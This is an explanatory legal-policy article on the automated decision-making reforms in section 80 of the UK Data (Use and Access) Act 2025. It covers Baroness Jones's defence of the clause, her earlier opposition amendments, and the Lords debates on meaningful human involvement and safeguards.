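# Baroness Jones of Whitchurch and the automated decision-making reforms in the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill

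## What the law said about automated decisions and what the Bill changed

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour member of the House of Lords, defended a change to British law on automated decisions as a junior minister in 2024 and 2025. The change was clause 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, now section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It covers decisions with serious consequences for a person, such as the refusal of a loan or a job, that are made without real human involvement. Until February 2026, an organisation could generally make such a decision only if it fell within one of three exceptions. Now it can make most of them without any special ground, as long as the person affected can find out about the decision and challenge it. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

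Jones joined the Lords in 2006, after twelve years as director of policy and public affairs at the trade union UNISON, according to the government's biography, *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch*. She was Labour's opposition spokesperson on science, innovation and technology from October 2023 until the 2024 election, and in that role debated the Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), which fell at that election. UK Parliament's *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* lists her as a minister from 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025. She served in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Department for Business and Trade at the same time, and was also a government whip. Her title was Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety, a post at the lowest ministerial rank.

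Jones opened the main Lords debate on the Bill, recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading*, by telling peers that the existing rules were unclear and that this held organisations back. The House had to decide whether an organisation should have to justify taking the human out of a serious decision before doing so, or whether letting people challenge the result was enough.

### The old rule

The UK GDPR is the main UK law on the use of personal data. It began as EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which the UK kept after Brexit and has since amended. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The "data subject" is the person the data is about.

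Article 22 gave data subjects a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision had a legal effect on them or affected them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing included profiling, which means using data to assess or predict things about a person. The right did not apply in three situations:

- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
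- domestic law required or authorised the decision, and also laid down suitable safeguards;
- the person had given explicit consent.

After the decision, a controller that had relied on contract or consent still had to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where the controller relied on legal authority, the safeguards came from section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 instead.

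Article 22 was stricter for special category data, which is personal data the law treats as especially sensitive, such as data on health, race, religion and sexual orientation. In addition to meeting one of the three exceptions, the controller needed either explicit consent to the use of this data or a ground of substantial public interest, and had to have suitable safeguards in place.

The article did not define "solely", so a reader could not tell from it how much a member of staff had to do before a decision no longer counted as automated. It also did not define a "similarly significant" effect.

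### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removes Article 22 and puts four new articles in its place.

**Article 22A** defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the data subject. The test for significance is the old one in slightly different words. The word "meaningful" is new to the text, and the Act does little to explain it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The definition matters because once a person has taken a meaningful part, the restrictions and safeguards in the next two articles no longer apply, and only the general rules of data protection remain. Peers argued at length about what should count as meaningful involvement.

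**Article 22B** holds what is left of the old prohibition. A controller may not take a significant decision by automated means alone if the decision rests even partly on special category data, unless it can meet one of these conditions:

- the decision rests entirely on personal data that the data subject has explicitly agreed to let the controller process;
- the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and a controller, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case the use of the sensitive data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

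Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 sets out what counts as substantial public interest. A contract alone is never enough to permit a solely automated decision based on sensitive data. The government's Explanatory Notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* present these rules as keeping the old conditions for sensitive data, which is broadly right. But under Article 22, a controller could rely on the contract exception and get explicit consent for the sensitive data alone. Read literally, Article 22B now requires that consent to cover all the personal data behind the decision, which is a little stricter.

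Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, and the Act creates a new one, "recognised legitimate interest", which covers a statutory list of purposes that ministers can add to. Article 22B also bars controllers from relying on this basis, even in part, for a significant decision that is solely automated, whatever kind of personal data they use.

Article 22B does not stop a controller from relying on the ordinary "legitimate interests" basis for an automated decision on non-sensitive data. This basis requires the controller to weigh its own interests against those of the individual. The old Article 22 made no exception for legitimate interests, however strong. Private companies get most of their new freedom from this change. Public authorities gain less because they cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their public tasks and must find another lawful basis.

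**Article 22C** is the price of that freedom. For every significant decision that is solely automated and uses personal data, sensitive or not, the controller must have safeguards in place that:

- give the data subject information about such decisions;
- enable the data subject to make representations about them;
- enable the data subject to obtain human intervention from the controller;
- enable the data subject to contest them.

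The last three safeguards closely follow the old list. The duty to inform is new, although controllers already had general duties elsewhere in the UK GDPR to tell people how their data is used. It is also rather loose, because Article 22C sets no minimum content, such as the reasons for a refusal. According to the Explanatory Notes, a controller may use either a personal notification or a general notice. On the government's reading, the information should be clear, easy to find and helpful to people using their rights.

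The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator that the Act replaces with an Information Commission, has described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026). This is accurate for ordinary data, but the prohibition remains for special category data.

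Article 22D gives the Secretary of State delegated powers to change how these rules work by regulations instead of a new Act. Regulations may specify that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in certain cases. They may also specify that certain kinds of decision do, or do not, have a similarly significant effect, but they cannot change the separate category of decisions with a legal effect. Finally, they may add to the safeguards, specify details such as how and when a controller must provide them, or rule out particular measures as inadequate.

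Regulations about the safeguards may not amend Article 22C, so a minister cannot use this power to delete any of the four safeguards. The other two powers have no such limit. If a minister declared that some minimal form of human checking was "meaningful", every decision checked that way would fall outside the safeguards without any change to Article 22C. Both Houses of Parliament must approve all such regulations under the affirmative procedure.

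### Police and intelligence services

Police forces and other law enforcement bodies are covered by a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018, where section 80 inserts similar rules as sections 50A to 50D, with several differences. Only decisions with an *adverse* effect count as significant because, according to the Explanatory Notes, people are unlikely to see most decisions by these bodies as positive. Decisions using sensitive data need either explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises them. Section 50B does not allow a contract as an alternative basis, and it does not add a test of substantial public interest.

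The larger departure is that a police force may withhold all four safeguards where necessary to avoid obstructing an inquiry or prejudicing the investigation of crime, or to protect public security, national security or the rights of others. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person concerned may never learn of the decision or the review. Ministers can also use regulations to amend the definitions in section 50A directly, a power Article 22D does not give them for the general rules.

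The intelligence services keep their existing regime, but with a new, much narrower definition of an automated decision. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently fall outside the definition if an officer could have stepped in but never did.

### An automated loan refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. A scoring model takes in her income, debts and repayment record, and the lender's system refuses her without any employee seeing the application. The refusal is solely automated. It is very likely significant too, because the ICO's draft guidance covers decisions that affect access to credit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026). The ICO (2026)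 consulted on that draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and in November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Under the old Article 22, a lender could refuse a loan application automatically only if a law authorised it, the decision was necessary for entering into the loan contract, or the applicant had explicitly consented beforehand. Otherwise, an employee had to have a real part in the decision. The lender's claim that the automated decision was necessary was open to dispute if its staff could have read the application themselves. After an automatic refusal, the lender had to let the applicant have a person look at the case, give her side of it and contest the outcome.

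Under the new rules the lender no longer needs an exception. It still needs a lawful basis for using her data, and can rely on legitimate interests if hers do not override its own. It must then give her information about the automated decision and a way to make representations, reach a human being and contest the refusal. For a lender that had relied on the contract exception, the duties after a refusal are much the same as before the reform, but it no longer has to show that automation was necessary.

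If the lender also asks about her medical history on the application form and the model uses her answer, the decision rests partly on health data and Article 22B applies. The lender can ask for her explicit consent, which on the article's wording must cover her income and repayment record as well as her health. Or it can argue that the decision is necessary for the contract and that using her health data serves a substantial public interest, though a business that is just trying to avoid bad debts would struggle to show the public interest. If she refuses consent, the lender realistically has to drop the health data from the model or have an employee take a meaningful part in the decision. She still has all four safeguards if she consents and the system turns her down. The old law would have left this lender in nearly the same position.

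### The Bill's passage and the date of the change

The Bill began in the Lords. A memorandum by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) records the Bill's dates of introduction and its progress between the two Houses.

- 23 October 2024: the government introduces the Bill.
- 19 November 2024: Jones moves the second reading, the debate on general principles.
- 16 December 2024: Grand Committee, where peers go through the text line by line, sits for its third day.
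- 21 January 2025: Report stage opens, with further amendments and votes.
- 5 February 2025: the Bill completes its passage through the Lords. It goes to the Commons the next day and finishes its stages there on 7 May.
- 19 June 2025: Royal Assent.

Clause 80 remained almost unchanged despite attempts to amend it. The list of amendments for Report stage, *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), contains eight amendments to the clause, including one to remove it, and proposals for two new clauses to follow it. An amendment from the Conservative Viscount Camrose would have required AI used in automated decisions to have due regard to five principles, including fairness and transparency. Peers rejected it by 112 votes to 79, according to the division record, also titled *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025).

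Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, as enacted, is in substance the clause that Jones defended in the Lords. A comparison with the clause as introduced, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, shows two differences. The drafters added a missing hyphen to "decision-making" and corrected a numbering error in section 50D.

Only the ministerial powers in section 80 to make regulations came into force on Royal Assent. The government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, scheduled the main data protection changes for about six months later, but they took seven and a half. Regulations made on 29 January 2026, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), brought the rest of section 80 into force on 5 February 2026. The regulations also preserve the old safeguards for decisions made before that date. If the lender had refused the loan on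 4 February, relying on the contract exception, the applicant would still have her rights under Article 22.

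## The minister's case and her earlier position in opposition

Jones made her main case for clause 80 on 19 November 2024, in her speeches opening and closing the second reading debate. She presented the clause as a fix for a confusing rule. Eight months earlier, speaking for Labour in opposition, she had tried to limit its forerunner in the DPDI Bill.

### The argument at second reading

According to Jones, organisations did not know when Article 22 let them make a decision by automated means alone, or which safeguards they then had to provide. Under the old rule, a lender had to judge whether its loan decisions came under Article 22 and, if they did, whether an exception applied. If it got either wrong, its decisions could be unlawful. A cautious lender would keep people doing work that software could do, while a less scrupulous one would have an employee approve the software's decisions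 without properly reviewing them. Hansard records that Jones complained to peers of "hollow attempts at token human involvement".

The point about token human checks is the stronger part of her argument because these checks harm the applicant too. Software has in effect refused the applicant, but the lender treats the decision as a human one and offers none of the safeguards that Article 22 attached to automated decisions. Clause 80 removes much of the reason for this pretence, because a lender that uses no sensitive data may now automate openly. Its only remaining reason to pretend would be to avoid the safeguards. On Jones's account, a token check could not lawfully do that, because human involvement must be meaningful "or else it does not count".

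Jones also said that the government had restored the accountability duties that the DPDI Bill would have cut. That Bill would, for example, have replaced data protection officers, who monitor compliance inside an organisation, with "senior responsible individuals". The duties matter for automated decisions because Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a controller to assess the risks in advance if it plans to evaluate people systematically by automated means and base significant decisions on the results. The lender therefore has to consider possible harm before it refuses anyone. But the DPDI Bill never became law, so these duties were still in force and did not need restoring. They make clause 80 safer than the earlier clause would have been, but they add nothing to the protection people already had.

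In her closing speech, Jones answered peers who feared the bill would weaken rights. Lord Vaux, a crossbencher, had understood the safeguards to apply only to decisions using special category data. She replied, correctly, that the safeguards would cover any significant decision taken solely by automated means.

She was less accurate about the test of meaningful human involvement. In Committee that December she said the government was trying to make sure "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine". The legal charity Public Law Project quoted the remark in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* and objected that a rubber-stamped decision would still escape the prohibition if it used no sensitive data. For such decisions, the test determines only whether the safeguards apply. Clause 80 discourages organisations from disguising automated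 decisions, but it also permits automated decisions about people's futures in far more cases than Article 22 did.

### The evidence that Article 22 was unclear

At second reading Jones gave no example of an organisation that had held back from automating decisions because of Article 22, and no estimate of how many had. She forecast that the whole Bill would generate £10 billion over ten years, but gave no figure for automated decisions. She expected digital identity services and a map of underground pipes and cables to bring in more than £8 billion over the same period.

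The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the government's estimates of what new rules will cost, rated the Bill's impact assessment fit for purpose. RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) bases that rating on the estimated cost to business and the treatment of small firms, so it has little bearing on whether Article 22 was unclear.

A more useful figure comes from the DPDI Bill's impact assessment, in which the government expected organisations to save about £7.3 million in compliance costs on AI and machine learning. That was roughly 2.5% of the £295 million or so expected from the whole Bill. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited the figure in a March 2024 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024). If Article 22 had been costing organisations a great deal in legal advice and pointless checks, the expected saving should have been larger. But compliance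 costs would not include projects that organisations never started, so the figure weakens Jones's claim without refuting it.

In the same debate Clement-Jones said that employers were already hiring and firing people without any human review. He gave no source, but if he was right, some organisations were ignoring Article 22 rather than being deterred by it. Viscount Camrose, then the Conservative minister, pointed to his government's consultation *Data: A New Direction*, which he said had shown a strong preference for rules that focus on outcomes and leave the process to organisations. That preference is not evidence that firms misunderstood the existing rule.

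The best evidence for Jones comes from Public Law Project, which opposed the clause but accepted that the meanings of "meaningful human involvement" and "similarly significant effect" were significantly uncertain, because courts had rarely considered either. It listed ways a human reviewer might fall short, such as not understanding the system, lacking the authority to overrule it or having too little time to check. It also cited the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a credit score supplied by an outside company could amount to a solely automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily enough. The judgment does not bind British courts, but it gave British lenders reason to doubt that having an employee sign off each loan was enough to prevent the decision from counting as solely automated.

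The uncertainty was real, but much of it concerned two phrases that are still in the law. "Meaningful" was already the test in the ICO's guidance, and clause 80 mostly moves it into the statute. For ordinary data, the clause makes mistakes less serious, more by removing the prohibition than by clearer drafting. A lender that overestimates its employee's role now risks failing to provide safeguards, where before it risked making a prohibited decision. Public Law Project thought the new text on safeguards was less explicit than section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the new Act repeals, about when and how to notify people of a decision.

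The Conservative front bench supported Jones. Lord Markham said at second reading that his party backed the government's position because automation speeds up commercial decisions, raises sales and productivity, and improves customers' experience. But he had a reservation about AI, and wanted peers to consider amending the Bill to deal with bias, unfairness and inaccuracy. Camrose took up the idea in an amendment on five AI principles, which was defeated.

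techUK, the technology industry's trade association, also supported the reforms. Its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) stressed low-risk uses such as personalised services. Most of these probably never had effects serious enough to fall within Article 22. If firms had avoided them because of the article, that would support Jones's claim that firms did not understand it.

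Conservative support was unsurprising because the previous government had written most of the clause and Camrose had defended it in very similar terms. In March 2024, when Jones was in opposition, Camrose said that the reforms would "clarify and simplify the rules", give organisations confidence and prepare the law for new technology.

### Clause 14 and Amendment 58

Clause 14 of the DPDI Bill also replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D and permitted most automated decisions that used no sensitive data. Labour peers attacked it. On 25 March 2024 Lord Bassam said that "we have moved from one clear position to another", a change he thought people could describe as "watering down or shifting the goalposts". By November Jones was calling the old position unclear and accusing the organisations evading it of trying to move the goalposts.

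Jones spoke on clause 14 two days after Bassam. She said it seemed to regulate automated decisions "by the backdoor", without the protections people had been promised. In a passage on children's data, she repeated a remark by the crossbencher Baroness Kidron that "safeguards do not constitute a right". Kidron was arguing that people were losing a right not to be subject to an automated decision and getting only ways to respond to one. As a minister, Jones described those same safeguards to peers as rights.

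However, she had not tried to save the old prohibition. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* for that day shows that Clement-Jones and the Conservative Lord Kamall gave notice that they would oppose the whole clause. Clement-Jones alone also proposed a change meant to extend one of its restrictions from sensitive data to all personal data. Jones did not add her name to either. Her own amendments accepted the new permission and tried to limit what ministers could do with it, which makes her later defence of clause 80 less of a reversal than it appears.

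Amendment 58 concerned the power to change the safeguards. Under clause 14, ministers could make regulations "adding or varying" safeguards, and could amend Article 22C to do so. The department maintained that ministers could not use this power to weaken anyone's protection, because it did not allow them to remove a safeguard. But the Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers bills give to ministers, warned in its *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024) that they could "vary" a safeguard by confining it to certain decisions or circumstances. For instance, a minister might have kept human intervention for mortgages and withdrawn it for small loans.

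The committee recommended that ministers be able to use the power only if this did not reduce the protection in Article 22C, and that the same limit apply to the parallel power for police and other law enforcement bodies. Jones put the first recommendation into legal wording in her Amendment 58 and the second in her Amendment 73. She told peers, "Surely 'vary' means that the safeguards can move in either direction."

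Camrose answered that ministers could not remove any safeguard written into the Bill, that they would have to consult the ICO and others before making regulations, and that both Houses would have to approve the result. Jones had already dismissed the last point in her speech, saying that "the limits on effective scrutiny of secondary legislation are manifest". Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them. When she pressed him, Camrose said that he understood the concern and that the government would look for a way to take it into account. Jones did not move either amendment.

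### Whether Article 22D meets her amendment

Jones's own government made the change, leaving the power to "vary" safeguards out of the new Bill from its introduction. Regulations under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* cannot amend Article 22C, so a minister could not now withdraw human intervention for small loans.

Amendment 58 would have forbidden any regulations whose *effect* was to reduce protection, which might have closed a small gap in the Act. Suppose ministers required lenders to respond to a request for human intervention within six months. On paper this would supplement the safeguard, but applicants could end up worse off if a court would otherwise have expected an answer within weeks. For law enforcement, section 50D gives ministers a parallel power over the safeguards but does not expressly ban amending them. However, it expressly lets ministers amend only the definitions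 in section 50A, so they probably cannot amend the safeguards, and Amendment 73 is met as well.

The larger problem is the two powers Amendment 58 did not cover, which let ministers specify what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. Public Law Project noted that both came from the DPDI Bill. In March 2024 Clement-Jones had described how a minister could use them to get round the safeguards. If an algorithm like the one that produced A-level grades during the pandemic were used again, he said, a minister could declare that its use had no similarly significant effect. His amendments would have let ministers use these powers only to widen protection.

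Clause 80 therefore gives Jones nearly everything that Amendment 58 asked for, but it falls short of the principle behind the amendment. In the same speech she had said that any powers under clause 14 should "enhance, rather than diminish, the protections" for people affected by automated decisions. Clause 80 also omits the minimum standards for human reviewers that she had proposed in a separate amendment.

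Two Lords committees criticised delegated powers in the new Bill, but they seem to have objected mainly to other clauses. Krupa (2024) reported in *UK data reform's ministerial discretionary powers questioned by lawmakers* that the Constitution Committee was "not satisfied" with the case for some of the powers. Public Law Project, which opposed the powers in clause 80, cited the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee only against clauses 70 and 71. Jones's change of position is much clearer on clause 70, which lets ministers add to the list of recognised legitimate interests. In opposition she had argued that there was no compelling reason to introduce this lawful basis. As a minister she argued that the list might need to change quickly, as a peer pointed out in Hansard's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025).

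At second reading, Jones defended the powers in clause 80 by saying they would "future-proof" the reforms, letting the government provide more legal certainty as technology changed. This is a reasonable argument for letting ministers declare that some new form of checking is *not* meaningful, but a weaker one for letting them declare that a doubtful form is good enough. The government could also point to the requirements for consultation and approval by both Houses, but Camrose had offered the same assurances in March 2024, when Jones was unwilling to rely on a vote in Parliament.

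Other peers remembered her amendments. In Grand Committee on 16 December 2024, the Conservative Lord Holmes sympathised with her over the many references to her previous work. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* records him saying that Christmas was turning into "a bit of the Ghost of Amendments Past for her", though he thought the amendments had been excellent. Camrose, who had also changed sides, had defended the power to decide by regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement when he was a minister nine months before. Now in opposition, he wanted to delete that power.

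## Peers' objections to the safeguards and the government's replies

Peers examined Clause 80 most closely in Grand Committee on 16 December 2024, when Jones answered for the government. Parallel Parliament (2024), which republishes Hansard, carries the exchange. When peers returned to the clause at Report on 21 January 2025, Lord Vallance, the Minister of State in her department, replied instead. The critics included Conservatives, crossbenchers and Labour's Lord Knight. Most of them accepted that the Bill contained safeguards but doubted that these would work.

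### Who has to act

At Report stage, Clement-Jones said that the clause made individuals responsible for enforcing their rights, and that companies should instead have to show why automation was permissible. He added that decisions based on postcode, nationality, sex or gender would have "weaker safeguards" than those based on sensitive data, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

He was right that companies no longer have to justify most automation. A lender must still set up the safeguards without waiting for a complaint, but an automatic refusal stands unless the applicant challenges it. People whose cases fitted none of the old exceptions used to get a human decision automatically, but now have to ask for one if a computer has made the decision.

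His point about postcodes was less accurate, because the Article 22C safeguards do not vary with the type of data. However, the general ban no longer covers decisions based on postcode, nationality or sex, because none of these is special category data in itself. That is still a real loss, since people suffer discrimination because of their sex or nationality, and a postcode can act as a rough substitute for ethnicity.

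In Committee, Clement-Jones had proposed banning solely automated decisions that breach the Equality Act 2010, reviving another amendment Jones had proposed in opposition. Jones replied that controllers must obey that Act anyway. They must, but a victim of discrimination has to suspect it before she can complain, which is hard if no employee has seen her case and a lender gives no reasons. At Report, Clement-Jones called for compulsory bias assessments. Neither minister really answered his point about the burden. Jones said that organisations would have to provide "stringent safeguards", and Vallance offered a code of practice.

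A right to challenge decisions is also less useful if it is hard to enforce. In the same Committee sitting, Clement-Jones tried to move all data protection cases into tribunals, which charge no fees and let people represent themselves. Vallance refused, arguing that claims for compensation belong in courts with strict rules of evidence.

An applicant whose lender ignores her can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) instead of suing. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported that critics were threatening the ICO with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of complaints. The accusation comes from the ICO's opponents and covers data protection complaints in general, but if it is fair, the applicant may have little choice except to sue.

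### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, a term the Bill did not define. Clement-Jones proposed a definition in Amendment 110, which Jones had herself tabled to the DPDI Bill. It would have required a reviewer with competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an analytical understanding of the data.

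Jones replied that the Bill already demanded more than a "tick-box exercise". She quoted ICO guidance that human involvement must be active, and said "the wording of the regulations here" underpinned it. Clement-Jones asked whether she meant that ministers would define the term in regulations or that the Bill already defined it, which was not his impression. According to Parallel Parliament's record of her speeches, she apologised for her wording and said it was "already in the Bill".

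The Bill did not define "meaningful human involvement", so a lender could not tell from the text how closely an employee had to read an application.

Clement-Jones's Amendment 123 would have required the Secretary of State to develop guidance with the ICO on what meaningful human involvement means, within six months of Royal Assent. Jones called it unnecessary because ministers could use their delegated power to describe what was or was not meaningful. He objected that he wanted the ICO to take the lead, so she might call his amendment undesirable but hardly unnecessary. She replied that the Secretary of State "does not define meaningful human involvement", which was best judged case by case with the help of ICO guidance. Clement-Jones said this was "slightly splitting hairs" and read out the power that lets ministers describe what is or is not meaningful.

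Knight asked how an organisation was supposed to make such a judgment. He said it would have to hope it had got the answer right, and that someone might "come after" it later if it had not. Jones said ICO guidance would clarify some of this and offered to write to peers.

She had justified the reform at second reading by saying that organisations did not know where they stood. His question was awkward for her because, on the point he raised, they would know little more than before.

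There is nevertheless a good case for leaving "meaningful" undefined. Vallance argued at Report stage that whether human involvement is meaningful depends on the context. Checking a disputed mortgage application may take an hour, and checking a small overdraft a few minutes. Firms might also use a precise definition to work out the least they could get away with.

A Dutch case raised by the crossbencher Viscount Colville gives this argument some support. Uber had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that human involvement in the process was "not … much more than a purely symbolic act", and noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. It ruled under the EU's Article 22, which has no definition either. Colville, however, worried that a British minister could make regulations declaring that kind of check sufficient.

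Vallance said that the ICO's existing test would still apply, which requires that someone review the decision and be able to alter it before it takes effect. The ICO published a new draft of its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. The draft still requires active involvement and rejects a "token gesture" (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Its criteria for a meaningful review include trained reviewers, according to Inside Privacy, and this brings the draft close to Amendment 110.

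Peers therefore got much of what they wanted, but only in guidance, and the draft appeared nearly eight weeks after the new rules came into force. The final version is due in winter 2026, according to the timetable on the ICO's *Technology* page. Until then, organisations have the old guidance and the draft. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, much as Knight's question implied they would.

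### Solely or predominantly automated

Amendment 114 would have extended the rules to "predominantly" automated decisions. Baroness Kidron, who supported it, wanted to stop controllers from escaping their duties by adding a trivial human step. Lord Clement-Jones said that the ICO had recommended something more radical in 2021.

Jones replied that a predominantly automated decision would already include meaningful human involvement, and so would not need the safeguards. Camrose also wanted a yes-or-no test, and said degrees of automation would "muddy the waters". Vallance later added that uncertainty about when the safeguards applied might deter organisations from using beneficial systems. Clement-Jones answered that a decision could lack meaningful human involvement and still be predominantly automated. At Report stage he said Jones's claim was open to dispute as long as the Bill did not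 define "meaningful human involvement".

The disagreement was partly about definitions. Under the Act, a decision with only a trivial human step is solely automated, so the law already covers the evasion that worried Kidron. Jones's reply was true by definition, since any decision that is not solely automated has meaningful human involvement. But she did not settle whether people need safeguards when human involvement is real but small.

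Suppose an underwriter reads every loan application and can overrule the credit score, but follows it 98 times out of 100. If her review counts as meaningful human involvement, a rejected applicant has no rights under Article 22C, even though the score almost always determines the result. Amendment 114 would probably have protected that applicant. But someone would have had to decide how much reliance on a score makes a decision "predominantly" automated, and the rules might have covered many lenders and insurers that use scores to assist their staff.

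The *SCHUFA* case is a useful test of both positions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only produced the score and the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument where the lender draws strongly on the score, because the applicant could otherwise be left with a lender unable to explain the score and an agency that owed no duties under Article 22.

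The court did this without a category of predominantly automated decisions. It looked for the stage at which the outcome was actually decided and found that no human was involved at that stage. Camrose's yes-or-no test can therefore handle such a case, provided courts look beyond the employee who signs the refusal.

British courts could take the same approach. Article 22A already requires them to consider profiling, and *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, part of the ICO's draft guidance, gives "decision" a broad meaning, including a conclusion that may influence what someone does next. A credit score could fit that description. But the safeguards would then bind the agency that produced the score, whereas Amendment 114 would have placed them on the lender, the organisation the applicant deals with.

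### The reviewer's competence and authority

An employee may review a case before the decision, which can take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, or afterwards, if the applicant asks for human intervention. Amendment 110 dealt with the earlier review. For the later one, Camrose proposed requiring the reviewer to have "sufficient competency and authority". Otherwise, he said, people might ask for help and get someone who neither understood the problem nor had the power to fix it. Lord Holmes wanted reviewers to have training as well.

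The Conservative peer Lord Kamall said that an airline's system had accepted his boarding pass at security but rejected it at the gate. He spent two hours with four or five members of staff, none of whom could explain the rejection. The airline later told him that its system had raised a flag.

Jones agreed that reviewers should be competent and able to correct a wrong outcome, but saw no need to specify their qualifications because the ICO's guidance already covered human review. Vallance gave the same answer at Report stage, noting that the guidance requires "authority and competence". Camrose did not press his amendment to a vote.

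The ministers and their critics agreed on the standard and differed only on whether to put it in the Act. The critics had the better argument, because guidance does not bind a lender and the regulator can change it without a vote in Parliament. A court might well hold that an employee with no power to change a refusal does not provide "human intervention", but an applicant would have to go to court to find out. Neither minister explained what harm Camrose's short addition would have done.

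### Notification and explanation

Holmes also proposed a right to a free, personalised, plain-language explanation of an automated decision. Lord Lucas, another Conservative, had a similar amendment. He argued that firms lack the staff to explain every rejection but that a machine can easily give its reasons. That was optimistic, because a system's explanation of its own decision may not describe how it reached it. Lucas partly acknowledged this at Report stage, when he warned that AI can invent things.

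Jones said the law already did what the peers wanted, because organisations had to tell people about automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Holmes asked whether she regarded notification as the same as a personalised response. She replied, "My understanding is that it would be", because every person affected would receive their own notification "rather than it just being on a website".

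However, a person can be notified individually without being told the reasons for a decision. Kamall had also applied for an account with an online bank, which rejected him two weeks later in an app message saying that it did not legally have to explain why. A refused borrower needs to know which facts counted against her so that she can check for errors, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed.

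Jones also promised more than the clause requires, since the Explanatory Notes accept a general notice, which could well be on a website.

The ICO has since moved closer to Holmes's position. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes the ICO's draft guidance as requiring "decision-specific information", so a lender could not just repeat its privacy notice. If the final guidance keeps this requirement, applicants should get something like the individual notice Jones described, though they still would not have the statutory right to an explanation that Holmes proposed.

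### The AI principles vote and the promised code

Peers voted on only one amendment to clause 80, Camrose's proposal on AI principles. He argued that an automated decision could comply with data protection law and still breach principles such as fairness or accountability. Since the government's planned AI legislation seemed aimed at the largest developers, he thought clause 80 might be the only AI-specific law covering most other uses. Vallance replied that two overlapping sets of principles would cause confusion. He said he could not see what one set would cover that the other would not, and Camrose gave no example. Clement-Jones supported the principles but doubted that they belonged in this Bill.

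The amendment failed by 79 votes to 112. UK Parliament's division list shows that all but nine of its supporters were Conservatives and that no Liberal Democrat voted on either side. Jones is not listed as voting. The public probably lost little from the defeat, because the amendment required "the AI programme" to have due regard to the principles. Software cannot owe a legal duty, and it was unclear who would have been responsible for a breach.

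Clement-Jones won a larger concession by proposing to delete clause 80 to draw out a commitment. Vallance promised that the government would require the ICO to produce a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions, as "an early priority" after Royal Assent. Clement-Jones called the clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill", said the code would go a considerable way towards repairing it, and withdrew his amendment.

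The government kept its promise, though the regulations requiring the code came into force only on 12 May 2026, almost eleven months after Royal Assent. Vallance had said that both Houses would have to approve them, but UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2026) records that the government used the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House votes against them.

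Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code must cover the use of personal data in AI and automated decisions, and must address children's data, one of Kidron's main concerns. Clement-Jones had asked whether the code would define meaningful human involvement, and what redress and transparency it would require. The regulations leave those matters to the regulator. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told a Commons committee that the government had drafted the regulations "at a high level" for that reason, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026).

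Murray also described ICO codes as "non-binding", so a lender will not break the law merely by departing from this one. But the code should carry more weight than the guidance Jones relied on in Committee. Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, and that the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. They do not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Work on it now falls to the Information Commission, which replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, as the culture department announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

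### The European Commission's review

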